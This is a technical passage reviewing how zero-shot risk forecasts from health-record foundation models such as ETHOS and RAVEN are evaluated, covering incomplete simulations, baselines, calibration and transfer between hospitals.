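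Suppose a study simulates 20 futures to estimate a newly admitted patient's risk of dying in hospital. Six reach the limit while the patient is still in hospital, and two of the other 14 end in death. The study excludes the six unfinished futures and reports a risk of 2/14, or 14%. The share of deaths would be 2/20, or 10%, if all six had ended in discharge, and 8/20, or 40%, if all six had ended in death. This range reflects only the missing endings, and sampling error adds further uncertainty.

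Discarding the six futures is sound only if they would have ended like the other 14. That is unlikely, because long and complicated stays produce more tokens and are more likely to reach the limit. Suppose 80% of a patient's futures are short stays with a 2% death rate, and 20% are long stays with a 20% death rate. The overall risk is 5.6%. If the limit cuts off half of the long stays, the finished futures give only 4.0%. The error is larger for patients who are more likely to have a long stay, so it can change the ranking of patients as well as their estimated risks.

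For readmission, the bias can instead raise the estimated risk. A simulation can stop as soon as the patient returns, perhaps on day 5, but one without a readmission has to continue through all 30 days. The limit is therefore more likely to remove simulations without a readmission. Nagarathnam and colleagues' rule for readmission has this asymmetry, since it discards only simulations that contain no readmission and end before the 30 days are over.

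Xiao and colleagues describe unfinished futures as "inconclusive rather than negative" and report how often they occur. For readmission to intensive care within two years, the original ETHOS model left exactly one of 20 futures unfinished for 47% of test cases, ten for 4.7% and 15 for 2.0%. In the last group, each risk estimate is based on five futures. Reinforcement learning made unfinished futures much rarer, so some of the improvement in AUROC may have come from having more usable futures per patient.

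When the model ends a simulated future too early, continuing the simulation is better than replacing it. Pang and colleagues discard such futures and generate others until they have 50, but the kinds of future that tend to end early remain underrepresented. In their tests of deaths, Nagarathnam and colleagues continue a simulation up to four times before discarding it, and they list completion rates among the things that further validation should assess.

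A test can also use the part of each future that the model did generate. Chandak and colleagues combine their comparison model's simulated futures into a Kaplan–Meier curve, a standard survival estimate that counts each future as event-free up to the point where it stops. This discards less information but assumes that stopping early is unrelated to risk, which is doubtful for the same reason as before.

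A high completion rate is not enough either, because a model can reach the end of the window by skipping events. The original ETHOS model in Xiao and colleagues' study generated 122 tokens per simulated year, while real records contained 244. *FlatASCEND* (2026) reports the opposite problem in a model of outpatient records, whose simulated futures covered a median of 10 days, compared with 154 days in the real continuations.

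Researchers should report how many simulated futures they used for each patient's estimate and how much time those futures cover. They can also calculate the AUROC and calibration twice, counting all unfinished futures first as negative and then as positive. If the results barely change, the missing endings are unlikely to matter much. A large change means the study needs longer simulations before it can support a conclusion about the model.

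### Comparisons that explain the score

An AUROC of 0.80 may be impressive for one disease and trivial for another. A simple model using only age, sex and earlier health care use shows how much of the score comes from older people and frequent patients having more illness. The RAVEN researchers trained such models on age, sex, race and ethnicity, and counts of earlier codes and visits, all from before the prediction time. Because these baselines are trained on labels, they are a demanding comparison for a zero-shot model.

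The study also needs a conventional supervised model, such as boosted trees, trained on the full records and tested on the same patients. This baseline shows what a hospital with labels could achieve without a foundation model. MEDS-Tab converts MEDS records into tables and supplies baseline methods. Both models should receive the same information where possible. After Stanford's codes were converted, RAVEN could use only 25% of the dataset's rows. The supervised models were not limited in this way, so the difference in scores reflects RAVEN's missing inputs as well as its lack of labels.

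Neither comparison isolates the effect of labels. RAVEN and the fine-tuned masked model in the same study differ in their pretraining objectives as well as in their use of labels. To isolate that effect, researchers have to take one set of pretrained weights and test it zero-shot, with a probe and after fine-tuning. Xiao and colleagues did this for 30-day readmission with two sizes of ETHOS:

| Method | AUROC, 9 million parameters | AUROC, 56 million parameters |
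|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, 20 futures | 0.739 | 0.749 |
| Logistic regression on frozen vectors | 0.620 | 0.637 |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 0.749 | 0.760 |

Fine-tuning on 140,466 labelled examples added only about 0.01 to the zero-shot AUROC. The linear probe did far worse than the zero-shot forecast, and also worse than boosted trees trained on token counts, which scored 0.716. A benchmark that used only linear probing would have suggested that this model was no better than a conventional method, although its zero-shot forecasts were better. However, Pang and colleagues' probes beat their model's zero-shot forecasts on all three tasks, so the size and direction of the gap between probing and zero-shot forecasting have to be measured for each model.

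Xiao and colleagues' probe used the vector at the discharge token, and another vector might have worked better. Their 95% interval for the smaller model's zero-shot AUROC, 0.7380 to 0.7391, is suspiciously narrow. With roughly 42,000 test discharges, of which perhaps a fifth led to readmission, a standard approximation gives an interval about ten times as wide. The wider interval does not threaten the large gap between the probe and the forecast, but it makes the gain of 0.01 from fine-tuning less certain. Some of that gain could also disappear if more than 20 futures were sampled per patient, since sampling error affects only the zero-shot score.

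### What to report

Researchers who oversample positive cases for a test set need to correct for this before reporting the AUPRC or calibration. Nagarathnam and colleagues tested 5,000 patients per task and aimed for at least 500 with the outcome, so an outcome with a true frequency of 1% could make up 10% of the sample. They then weighted the patients to restore the original frequency. An overall score is also not enough, because performance can differ by age. In their results for sickle cell crises, the AUROC was 0.915 in adults but between 0.820 and 0.847 in the children's age groups.

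The table lists the minimum that a zero-shot study should report, with one of the October study's in-hospital mortality tests as an example.

| Item | What to state | Example from *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Value and interval, with the baselines | 0.868 from one training run |
| AUPRC | Value and frequency of the outcome | 0.329, with an outcome frequency of 1.95% |
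| Calibration | Predicted and observed risks, before any recalibration | Not among the study's metrics |
| Subgroup results | AUROC and calibration by age, sex and other relevant groups | Not among the study's metrics |
| Number of positives | Positive cases, predictions and patients | 836 positive cases in 42,973 predictions; a patient can contribute several |
| Number of samples | Futures per prediction, token limit and unfinished futures | 20 futures, limit of 4,096 tokens, unfinished futures excluded |
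| Labels used at any stage | Pretraining targets, model selection, recalibration and scoring | Validation labels to choose α; test labels for scoring |

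## What zero-shot tests have found

Zero-shot forecasts have often ranked patients as well as conventional models trained on labels, and sometimes better. But in the few studies that also fine-tuned the same pretrained model, the fine-tuned version had the higher AUROC. How good zero-shot prediction looks therefore depends heavily on the supervised model it is compared with.

### Events during and soon after a hospital stay

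In 2024 Renc and colleagues pretrained ETHOS, an early demonstration of zero-shot prediction, on 90% of the patients in MIMIC-IV and tested it on the rest. At admission, it predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.921 across 43,309 admissions, 2% of which ended in death. For deaths in intensive care, the AUROC was 0.927.

These were strong scores for a model without task labels, but the comparison with supervised models was loose. Renc and colleagues mostly compared ETHOS with results from earlier studies, which used different patient cohorts, some of them from MIMIC-III. The published AUROCs for death in intensive care ranged from 0.642 to 0.918, a spread so wide that much of it probably comes from differences in patients and task definitions. ETHOS scored above the best of these, but below the best published results for readmission to hospital (0.749 against 0.791) and to intensive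 care (0.807 against 0.82). For readmission to intensive care after a brain haemorrhage, the test had only 174 cases, and the 95% interval for ETHOS, 0.402 to 0.839, was too wide to rank it against other models.

One of the paper's largest gains came from a comparison with unequal inputs. ETHOS identified the correct payment category, out of 771, for 84.8% of hospital stays, compared with 52% for an earlier language model. The earlier model was given only the discharge note, while ETHOS had the coded events of the stay, and American hospitals assign payment categories largely from codes.

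ARES, the 2025 follow-up, uses ETHOS to update a patient's risks throughout a hospital stay. This time Renc and colleagues gave every method the same training and test patients. One baseline, MEDS-Tab, summarised each patient's record over several time windows and trained boosted trees on the summaries. The others came from an existing benchmark for emergency departments and used a smaller set of preselected variables. The table gives the AUROCs from Renc and colleagues' preprint.

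| Outcome | ETHOS, zero-shot | Boosted trees (MEDS-Tab) | Best emergency benchmark model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.936 | 0.887 | – |
| Admission to intensive care | 0.927 | 0.918 | – |
| Unusually long stay | 0.849 | 0.815 | – |
| Any of these three | 0.899 | 0.879 | – |
| Admission to hospital, predicted at triage | 0.912 | 0.846 | 0.823 |
| Death or intensive care within 12 hours of triage | 0.937 | 0.814 | 0.888 |
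| Return to the emergency department within 72 hours | 0.740 | 0.696 | 0.698 |

ETHOS had the highest AUROC on all seven tasks, and this is much better evidence than the 2024 comparison because the models were tested on the same patients. However, the boosted trees may not have been a strong baseline. For death or intensive care within 12 hours, their AUROC of 0.814 was below that of a logistic regression from the emergency benchmark (0.869) and barely above that of the five-level urgency score nurses assign at triage (0.807). Trees with access to the whole record should not do worse than a regression on a few selected variables, unless the summaries left out something useful or the training went badly. ETHOS's lead on this task falls from 0.123 over the trees to 0.049 over the best benchmark model.

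Renc and colleagues acknowledge that they compared ETHOS only with classical methods and that more advanced methods could score higher. They did not fine-tune ETHOS, so the results cannot show how much training on labels would have improved it.

ETHOS did not lead in every group of patients either. Among patients whose race was not recorded (42% of the test patients), the boosted trees predicted admission to intensive care better (0.953 against 0.933). ETHOS's AUROC for death in hospital was also lower in this group, at 0.890.

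The preprint calls ETHOS's calibration for hospital deaths excellent because its Brier score was 0.014. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. But only 1.85% of patients died, so predicting 1.85% for everyone would already give a Brier score of 0.018. ETHOS's score was about a quarter lower, which is a real improvement but a much smaller one than "excellent" suggests. The calibration curves, which are better evidence, were close to the diagonal for most tasks, with larger errors among patients to whom ETHOS gave a very high probability of admission from triage.

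A high score during a stay can also come too late to help. In one example, the predicted risk of intensive care rose to nearly 100% when the code for inserting a breathing tube entered the record. Renc and colleagues say clinicians should read such a jump as a sign of severity, not as an alert they could act on.

By contrast, simulated futures from PedsFM, the model of children's hospital stays, did much worse than boosted trees at predicting death within seven days. Chanci and colleagues also trained probes on PedsFM's vectors, which made the comparison fairer than most. ARES used 100 futures per patient and PedsFM used 20, while ETHOS learned from about 257,000 patients' records and PedsFM from 65,228 hospital stays. Because the two studies differ in so many ways, we can't tell from them why simulation beat boosted trees in one and did worse in the other.

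### Diagnoses months or years ahead

In *Zero-shot medical event prediction using a generative pretrained transformer*, Redekop, Wang and colleagues (2025) used two decades of records from 2.4 million patients at the University of California, Los Angeles. They pretrained a next-token model on data from before 2022 and tested it on later data, which few other studies do.

The researchers tested 12 diagnoses, including heart failure, lupus and pancreatic cancer. For each patient who later received one of these diagnoses, they cut off the record three or six months before the diagnosis and let the model continue it. The model always followed its single most probable path instead of sampling many futures. The researchers counted a disease as predicted if its code was among the N most probable tokens at any step. Raising N makes the test more sensitive but produces more false alarms.

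At N = 20, the model identified 53.6% of heart failure cases three months ahead and wrongly flagged 10.3% of other patients. If 100 of 10,000 patients were about to develop heart failure, the model would find about 54 of them and flag about 1,020 of the rest, so only about one alert in 20 would be correct. The model did better on liver cancer, finding 46.5% of cases and wrongly flagging 1.9% of other patients. But liver cancer is much rarer, so most alerts could still be false.

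For the supervised comparison, Redekop and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the frozen model's averaged vectors. They call this fine-tuning, but it is a linear probe. They set the probe's threshold to match the false-positive rate of the zero-shot forecast at N = 1, then compared the share of cases each method found. This is a sensible way to compare a probability with a yes-or-no forecast, and both methods used the same pretrained weights. However, the probe was not a strong baseline, because the researchers did not tune its training settings.

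Even so, three months ahead, the probe found more cases than the zero-shot forecast for eight of the 12 diagnoses in the results table. The zero-shot forecast found more for three (liver cancer, rheumatoid arthritis and lupus), and neither found any pancreatic cancer. Averaged across the 12 diagnoses, the probe found 7.2% of cases and the zero-shot forecast found 4.7%. The largest differences were for chronic kidney disease (17.2% against 9.4%) and chronic ischaemic heart disease (19.6% against 11.8%).

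These figures need caution because the paper reports some of them inconsistently. Redekop and colleagues put the average gain from training at 3.3 percentage points, but their table gives 2.6. In the text, the zero-shot forecast finds 5.73% of heart failure cases at three months and 4.57% at six, but the table gives 4.57% for both. If the table repeats the six-month figure at three months by mistake, it understates the three-month zero-shot result.

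They also report that the codes generated for a patient's next visit had an average precision of 0.614 and a recall of 0.524. Those figures include codes that the patient already had, so they are weak evidence of how well the model predicts new disease.

Pang and colleagues made a more direct comparison by fine-tuning CEHR-XGPT, which raised its AUROC on all three tasks. The model had learned from diagnoses, drugs and procedures but not from laboratory results. Including those results might have improved both the forecasts and the trained classifiers.

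CEHR-XGPT also represents time more precisely than ETHOS. It has a separate token for each number of days between visits, up to 1,080, so it can distinguish a return after 29 days from one after 31. Pang and colleagues chose this scheme partly because real visits cluster at intervals such as 7 and 14 days, which broad time bins hide. Their zero-shot model still performed worse than its fine-tuned version on 30-day readmission, so coarse time tokens cannot be the only reason that zero-shot forecasts underperform.

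The most extensive test of simulation used Comet, which Waxler and colleagues trained on 118 million patients. On 78 tasks covering new diagnoses, the course of existing diseases and hospital operations, Comet generally matched or beat supervised models trained separately for each task. Its predictions also improved as the model and its training data grew. The comparison with supervised models is relevant to a hospital choosing between Comet and a conventional classifier, but it is weaker evidence about the role of labels, because Comet may win through the amount of its training data alone.

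### RAVEN's forecasts of seven diseases

*Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* describes the most detailed zero-shot test of disease onset among these studies. Its model, RAVEN, was pretrained on records from NYU Langone Health in New York. The full dataset covers 1.29 million patients from 2013 to 2023, with 70% of patients used for pretraining and 15% for testing.

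RAVEN predicts all the codes of a patient's next visit at once, since events within a visit often have no meaningful order. A separator token after each visit carries the date of the next visit, which sets how far ahead the model predicts. To estimate the risk of dementia within two years, the researchers add a separator dated two years ahead and combine the model's outputs for about 50 dementia diagnosis and drug codes.

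The fine-tuned masked model in the comparison was pretrained on the same patients as RAVEN. The three simulation models generated 64 futures per prediction. The table shows the results at two years, with the AUPRC in brackets for the first two models. The two-year and five-year results include only diseases that first appeared after the first year.

| Disease | Frequency | RAVEN, zero-shot | Masked model, fine-tuned | Simulation models, range of AUROC |
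|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia | 0.75% | 0.789 (0.037) | 0.731 (0.050) | 0.677–0.704 |
| Knee osteoarthritis | 2.41% | 0.726 (0.057) | 0.744 (0.064) | 0.606–0.672 |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 2.19% | 0.691 (0.052) | 0.704 (0.055) | 0.544–0.629 |
| Heart failure | 1.09% | 0.857 (0.078) | 0.862 (0.085) | 0.656–0.733 |
| Heart attack | 0.84% | 0.793 (0.031) | 0.818 (0.049) | 0.579–0.604 |
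| Pancreatic cancer | 0.05% | 0.693 (0.002) | 0.607 (0.001) | 0.494–0.502 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.32% | 0.910 (0.022) | 0.905 (0.021) | 0.736–0.828 |
| Mean | | 0.780 (0.040) | 0.767 (0.046) | 0.626–0.662 |

RAVEN's higher mean AUROC depends entirely on pancreatic cancer, which had 143 positive cases among 283,814 predictions. Without that disease, both models average 0.794. The fine-tuned model had the higher AUROC for four of the seven diseases and the higher AUPRC for five. For dementia, RAVEN ranked patients better overall (higher AUROC), but the fine-tuned model put more of the true cases near the top of its list (higher AUPRC), which matters more to a clinic that can follow up only a few people.

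At five years, the fine-tuned model scored slightly higher on both measures, with a mean AUROC of 0.757 versus 0.752 and a mean AUPRC of 0.136 versus 0.116. The simulation models had mean AUROCs of 0.638 to 0.659.

The two models were also pretrained differently, so the small gap between them does not measure how much labels help. If next-visit prediction is a better way to pretrain, a fine-tuned RAVEN might beat both models.

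For dementia, the 95% interval for RAVEN's AUROC is 0.775 to 0.801, while the fine-tuned model's is 0.729 to 0.733. Two models tested on the same patients should have intervals of similar width, so the researchers may have scored the fine-tuned model on a different sample or calculated its interval differently. The simulation models have wider intervals than RAVEN. The interval for one of them on heart failure is 0.666 to 0.747, about six times as wide as RAVEN's for the same condition, which suggests a much smaller test sample.

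The low scores of the simulation models do not show that simulation in general is poor. Two of the three advanced in fixed three-month steps, as if every patient attended four times a year. The third generated its own gaps between visits, as ETHOS does, and had the lowest mean AUROC at two years. All three were trained on about 900,000 patients, less than 1% of the number used to train Comet. Their AUROCs of about 0.5 for pancreatic cancer are expected when the disease almost never appears in 64 simulated futures and nearly all patients therefore have the same predicted risk of zero. SCOPE or REACH might have helped with this problem. But the gap was also large for knee osteoarthritis, which is nearly 50 times as common, so sampling error is unlikely to explain most of it.

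More data helped RAVEN more than a larger network did. Pretraining on the full dataset instead of a tenth of it raised the mean two-year AUROC from 0.755 to 0.780. A version with 2.8 million parameters reached 0.764, which is 0.016 below the main model with 144 million. At five years, the two differed by only 0.004.

### Age, sex and repeated codes

Some of RAVEN's high scores come from easy distinctions between patients. Its AUROC of 0.910 for prostate cancer benefits from ranking men above women and older men above younger ones. Among men aged 40 to 60, the AUROC falls to 0.651, compared with 0.614 for a logistic regression trained on demographics and past use of health care.

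More of the predictive signal remains for heart failure. Among women aged 40 to 60, RAVEN's AUROC was 0.788, compared with 0.666 for the best simple model. When the researchers restricted the tests for six of the diseases to plausible patients, RAVEN beat the simple trained models in all 12 comparisons. Its forecasts therefore use information from the medical history beyond age, sex and number of visits.

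To stop the model from mainly learning to repeat chronic diagnoses, the researchers reduced the training weight of codes that a patient already had. If a code has appeared c times before, its weight is λᶜ, down to a fixed minimum. With λ = 0.5, the setting in the main results, a code's first occurrence has a weight of 1 and its fourth has a weight of 1/8. Setting λ to 1 turns the adjustment off.

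The effect of lowering λ depended on whether the test counted only first diagnoses or every occurrence. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.25 nearly doubled the share of patients with a first heart attack for whom RAVEN raised an alert no later than the diagnosis. Over the same range, the AUPRC for all occurrences, including repeats, tended to fall. A benchmark that counted every occurrence would therefore have favoured the model that gave fewer early warnings.

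On the first-onset tests, which already exclude patients with the disease, the adjustment had a much smaller effect. With λ = 0.5 instead of 1, the mean AUROC rose from 0.772 to 0.780 at two years and from 0.751 to 0.752 at five. Test design affected the results more than the change to training did. The researchers cite these AUROC results to support choosing 0.5, so the gain may be slightly overstated.

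### RAVEN's predicted risks

RAVEN's raw scores rank patients but can't be used as probabilities, partly because the researchers score a disease by adding up the log-odds of its codes and converting the total into a probability. If each of 50 dementia codes had a probability of 1%, each would have log-odds of −4.6. The total would be −230, which converts to a dementia risk of practically zero, even though the chance of receiving at least one of those codes must be at least 1%.

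The results fit this explanation. At two years, the expected calibration error (ECE) for dementia was 0.0075, which equals the frequency of the disease and is what predicting zero risk for everyone would give. But for prostate cancer, which has only three codes, the ECE was 0.0224, seven times the frequency of the disease, so the average predicted risk must have been much too high.

The mean ECE across the seven diseases was 0.0132, which looks small only because the diseases are rare. The Brier skill score is more informative here. It compares a model's Brier score with that of predicting the average risk for everyone. It averaged −0.152 at two years and −0.074 at five, so the constant prediction was better on average.

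The researchers corrected this with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve relating raw scores to observed outcomes. The mean ECE fell to 0.00085 at two years and from 0.0452 to 0.0032 at five. The mean Brier skill score rose to 0.015 at two years and 0.038 at five, so the corrected probabilities were only slightly more accurate than predicting the average risk for everyone. The ranking, and therefore the AUROC, stayed the same.

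This correction used labels from the validation patients for each disease and window, so the corrected probabilities are no longer zero-shot, although the underlying ranking still is.

Platt scaling also treats each time window separately, so it does not ensure that predicted risks are consistent across windows. The chance of developing a disease within five years cannot be lower than the chance within two. Yet when the researchers used RAVEN to predict risk within one, two, three, four and five years, the raw score rose or stayed level throughout for only 20 to 47% of predictions, depending on the disease. The score can fall as the window lengthens because RAVEN was trained to predict which codes will appear at a visit on a given date, not which will appear by that date. EveryQuery, which was trained on questions about whole windows, produced consistent scores much more often.

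The ranking alone can still be useful. If a hospital reviewed the 5% of predictions with the highest heart failure scores, it would find 37% of the cases that appear in the second year. About 8% of the reviewed predictions would be true cases, compared with 1.1% of a random selection. For pancreatic cancer, even the top 1% of predictions at five years would contain fewer than one true case in 100.

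### RAVEN at Stanford

The researchers also applied RAVEN to 2,212 test patients in EHRSHOT, without training it on any Stanford data, to predict first diagnoses of six diseases within a year of discharge. Many EHRSHOT events had codes with no equivalent in RAVEN's vocabulary, which left RAVEN with about 25% of the data rows. Equivalents existed for 92% of medication events, but only 29% of diagnosis events and no vital signs.

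RAVEN scored well for a model given so little of the record. For high blood pressure, the version with λ = 0.5 had an AUROC of 0.702, higher than any of the four Stanford baselines trained on up to 128 labelled examples per class. For pancreatic cancer, it reached 0.784. When the baselines were trained on all the training labels, the best one did better than RAVEN on every task, with 0.718 for high blood pressure and 0.885 for pancreatic cancer.

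The published comparison is more favourable to RAVEN because it uses the best of three versions for each disease. No single value of λ was best for every disease, and a hospital without labels would not know which version to choose. Choosing the strongest of four supervised baselines after the test inflates the supervised score in the same way, so neither score is a reliable estimate of the performance a hospital would get.

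Two of the tasks also have too few positive cases to compare the models reliably. Lupus had 20 and coeliac disease had 21. RAVEN's best AUROC for lupus was 0.763, with a 95% interval from 0.661 to 0.872, which includes the best baseline's 0.793.

### General language models

The RAVEN researchers also tested MedGemma-27B, a medical language model, on the same seven diseases. They gave it each patient's history as structured text, asked for the probability of the disease, and averaged up to 50 answers. Its mean AUROC was 0.659 at two years and 0.638 at five, about the same as the simulation models and well below RAVEN. It did best on heart attacks, with an AUROC of 0.748 at two years.

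The prostate cancer result suggests that this test underestimated the model's ability. MedGemma scored 0.659, but about 60% of the patients are women, so ranking patients only by sex, with men above women, would score about 0.8. A language model can certainly state that prostate cancer occurs in men. The researchers kept only the most recent part of long histories, which may have removed basic details about some patients. There may also have been problems with the prompt or with extracting the answers.

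*ClinicRealm* (2026) compares general language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek's V3 and R1, with conventional models trained on structured records. The conventional models did better when they had many labelled patients to train on, but when labels were scarce, the language models often did better without using any labels. Similarly, in RAVEN's Stanford test, zero-shot prediction beat some classifiers trained on few examples but lost to the best ones trained on all the available examples.

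EHR-R1 is a language model of up to 72 billion parameters that its developers trained on many tasks from MIMIC-IV. On EHRSHOT, its zero-shot AUROC was about 10% higher than GPT-4o's. The gain shows that training on one hospital's records can help a language model at another, but EHR-R1's training had already included related prediction tasks with known answers. The comparison also does not show how close either model comes to a classifier trained on Stanford labels.

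GPT-4o and the two DeepSeek models are well behind the language models of late 2026, so these results are a poor guide to what the newest models could do with the same records.

### Zero-shot and label-trained scores side by side

The table shows results for models of structured records. Scores are AUROCs, except those from Redekop and colleagues, which are the share of cases found at the same false-positive rate. The RAVEN scores at Stanford are for the version with λ = 0.5.

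| Study | Task | Zero-shot | Label-trained | Type of comparator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renc and colleagues, ETHOS | Death in intensive care | 0.927 | 0.918 | Published model, different patients |
| Renc and colleagues, ARES | Death in hospital | 0.936 | 0.887 | Boosted trees |
| Chanci and colleagues, PedsFM | Death within seven days | 0.868 | 0.952 | Boosted trees |
| RAVEN researchers | Seven diseases, two years | 0.780 | 0.767 | Different pretrained model, fine-tuned |
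| RAVEN researchers | Seven diseases, five years | 0.752 | 0.757 | Different pretrained model, fine-tuned |
| RAVEN researchers | High blood pressure at Stanford | 0.702 | 0.718 | Best of four local models |
| RAVEN researchers | Pancreatic cancer at Stanford | 0.784 | 0.885 | Best of four local models |
| Redekop and colleagues | Twelve diagnoses, three months | 4.7% | 7.2% | Same model, linear probe |
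| Xiao and colleagues, small ETHOS | Readmission within 30 days | 0.739 | 0.749 | Same model, fine-tuned |
| Pang and colleagues, CEHR-XGPT | Readmission in heart failure patients | 0.668 | 0.695 | Same model, fine-tuned |
| Pang and colleagues, CEHR-XGPT | Heart failure after diabetes | 0.787 | 0.833 | Same model, fine-tuned |
| Pang and colleagues, CEHR-XGPT | Bypass surgery within a year | 0.900 | 0.913 | Same model, fine-tuned |

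In all three comparisons in the table where the zero-shot model scored higher, it was compared with a different model, and in one of them the patients also differed. When researchers fine-tuned the same network on labels, its ranking of patients improved by between 0.010 and 0.046. The gain was smallest for 30-day readmission in the ETHOS study and largest for heart failure after diabetes, the task with the longest horizon. Labels may help more with longer forecasts, but only two research groups produced these comparisons, which is too few to establish this.

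Linear probes are less consistent. They usually beat zero-shot forecasts in the studies by Redekop and by Pang but lost badly in Xiao's, so when a zero-shot forecast beats a probe, that is weak evidence that labels would add nothing. Overall, the studies best support the view that a zero-shot forecast can come close to a fine-tuned model in ranking patients at the hospital that supplied its pretraining data. The Stanford results, from a model that could read only a quarter of the record, are less encouraging.

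## Calibration and transfer to new hospitals

When a model is used at a hospital that did not supply its pretraining data, it can rank patients well by risk but still predict their risks incorrectly. In the few studies that have tested this, ranking held up best for death and worst for events that depend on how a hospital works, such as transfer to intensive care. Even when the ranking is good, the predicted risks usually need correcting with local data.

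### What differs between hospitals

Hospitals differ in their patients and in how often outcomes occur. *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model* applied Stanford's CLMBR-T-base to data from SickKids, where the median inpatient was 7 years old, and from MIMIC-IV, where the median was 56. At SickKids, 0.6% of patients died in hospital, compared with 3.6% in MIMIC-IV. Stays of a week or more made up 16% of the total at SickKids and 28% in MIMIC-IV.

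Some differences in frequency come from how the task is defined. In the same study, 0.6% of the MIMIC-IV patients were readmitted within 30 days, while Lee and colleagues found 20% in a later version of the same database. The multi-center study picked one admission per patient at random, which lowers the rate because patients who are readmitted often count only once, but a gap this wide probably also reflects differences in definitions or data conversion. A hospital that adjusts a model to its own readmission rate therefore has to use the rate for exactly the task the model predicts.

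Hospitals also record different amounts of detail. Burkhart and colleagues moved a model from Boston (MIMIC-IV) to the University of Chicago. In their data, the first 24 hours of a stay produced an average of 97 tokens in Boston and 405 in Chicago. Long records in Boston mostly belonged to very ill people. Boston test patients whom an outlier detector flagged averaged 467 tokens, and 87% were in intensive care within a day. Chicago patients whom the detector did not flag averaged 352 tokens, but only 9% were in intensive care. A model trained in Boston could learn that a long record means critical illness and then be used at a hospital where it means routine monitoring.

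Missing test results are similarly ambiguous. Doctors may have seen no reason to order the test, or the laboratory's results may never reach the dataset.

### Codes outside the model's vocabulary

A model of structured records can process only the codes in its vocabulary. If software cannot translate a hospital's code into one of these, it usually drops the event. If the invented patient with diabetes had been treated at a European hospital with its own laboratory and pharmacy codes, the model's input would probably omit any test or prescription whose code could not be translated.

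| Event | Entry at the new hospital | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | Diagnosis code with a match | E11 |
| Haemoglobin A1c, 76 mmol/mol (9.1%) | Local laboratory code, no match | Nothing |
| Order for metformin | Local pharmacy code, no match | Nothing |
| Creatinine, 150 µmol/L (1.7 mg/dL) | Code with a match, but nobody converted the unit | creatinine · Q10 |

The model now receives a record showing diabetes, no treatment, no sign of poor control and a worse kidney result than the patient's real one. It cannot distinguish a dropped event from one that never happened.

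A model can miss many of a new hospital's events even when the records are in a shared format. The multi-center study converted both of its datasets to OMOP, a common standard for health records, yet the Stanford model processed 51% fewer events than a locally pretrained model at SickKids and 31% fewer in MIMIC-IV. Continuing the pretraining on local records did not recover the missing events, because the vocabulary stayed the same.

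*Large language models are powerful electronic health record encoders* (Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger loss for CLMBR-T-base on UK Biobank, a research cohort with linked British medical records. After about two weeks of mapping, only 7,969 of the 50,702 codes (16%) had a match. These covered 25% of the events, and the researchers excluded the rest. *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* also cites missing information and incompatible coding as problems for RAVEN at Stanford.

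A language model can avoid the fixed vocabulary by using code descriptions instead of the codes themselves. Hegselmann and colleagues turned each record into a list of these descriptions, converted it to a vector with the general text-embedding model Qwen3-Emb-8B, and fitted a logistic regression to UK Biobank labels. The mean AUROC was 0.751, compared with 0.736 for CLMBR-T-base. When they restricted the language model to codes in CLMBR-T-base's vocabulary, its mean AUROC was 0.743, so about half of its small lead came from the larger vocabulary.

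CLMBR-T-base lost surprisingly little with three quarters of the events missing, partly because records are redundant. In a separate test on EHRSHOT, removing a whole category such as medications had little effect on the language model's scores, although laboratory results mattered for predicting laboratory results. The local labels probably also helped CLMBR-T-base, and a zero-shot forecast would not have had them.

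Models that read text can also forecast poorly without labels. Hegselmann and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, a text-generating model related to the embedding model, for yes-or-no predictions on the EHRSHOT tasks. Its mean zero-shot AUROC was 0.611, while the embedding model reached 0.733 with a classifier fitted to 128 examples per class. Qwen3-8B is small by the standards of late 2026, so larger models may do better.

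### Correcting for a different outcome frequency

If only the frequency of the outcome changes between two hospitals, a simple formula corrects the predicted risks. Let π₁ be the frequency at the old hospital and π₂ the frequency at the new one. The odds that correspond to a probability p are p/(1 − p), and the correction is

new odds = old odds × [π₂/(1 − π₂)] ÷ [π₁/(1 − π₁)].

Suppose a model trained at a hospital where 10% of patients have the outcome predicts a 30% risk for a patient, and 2% of patients at the new hospital have it.

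1. The predicted odds are 0.30/0.70 = 0.429.
2. The outcome odds are 0.02/0.98 = 0.0204 at the new hospital and 0.10/0.90 = 0.111 at the old one, a ratio of 0.184.
3. The new odds are 0.429 × 0.184 = 0.079, which is a risk of 0.079/1.079, or about 7%.

Dividing the risk by five, because the outcome is five times rarer, would give 6%, which is close. For high risks, this shortcut gives far too low a result. The formula reduces a prediction of 90% to 62%, while dividing by five reduces it to 18%.

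The formula follows from Bayes' theorem. A patient's odds of having the outcome equal the population's odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times as common the patient's record is among people with the outcome as among people without it. In the example, it is 0.429/0.111, or 3.9. The correction keeps the likelihood ratio and replaces the population's odds.

The multi-center study used the same formula in its few-shot tests to undo the effect of training on balanced samples, so its few-shot calibration scores already depend on knowing the local outcome rate. However, a hospital could apply the correction without labels for individual patients, using only a count of how many had the outcome.

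Adjusting a model's predicted risks for the outcome's frequency at a new hospital assumes that patients with the outcome have the same kinds of record at both hospitals, and that patients without it do too. This assumption holds when researchers balance a sample by randomly discarding patients from the larger group. It often fails between hospitals, because whatever makes the outcome more common at one hospital usually also changes which kinds of patients have it.

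Suppose frail patients have a 30% risk at both hospitals and all others have a 1% risk. At the old hospital, 31% of patients are frail, so the overall frequency of the outcome is 10%. At the new one, 3.4% are frail, so it is 2%. A model that predicts 30% for a frail patient is right at both hospitals, but correcting for the lower overall frequency would wrongly reduce this prediction to 7% at the new one. The correction assumes that the mix of patients with the outcome is the same at both hospitals, but frail patients make up 93% of that group at the old hospital and only about half at the new one.

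The model's average prediction at the new hospital helps distinguish the two situations. In the frailty example, it is 2%, which matches the observed frequency, so no correction is needed. If the formula's assumption held instead, the same model would predict an average of about 8%, far above the true 2%. Hospitals often differ in both ways, and a matching average does not prove that the individual risks are right.

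Coding habits and hospital policy can also make the assumption false. If one hospital records heart failure only when it is severe, its patients with that code will look sicker than those at a hospital that also records mild cases. If one intensive care unit admits patients who would be treated on a ward elsewhere, its "admitted to intensive care" label will include less sick patients.

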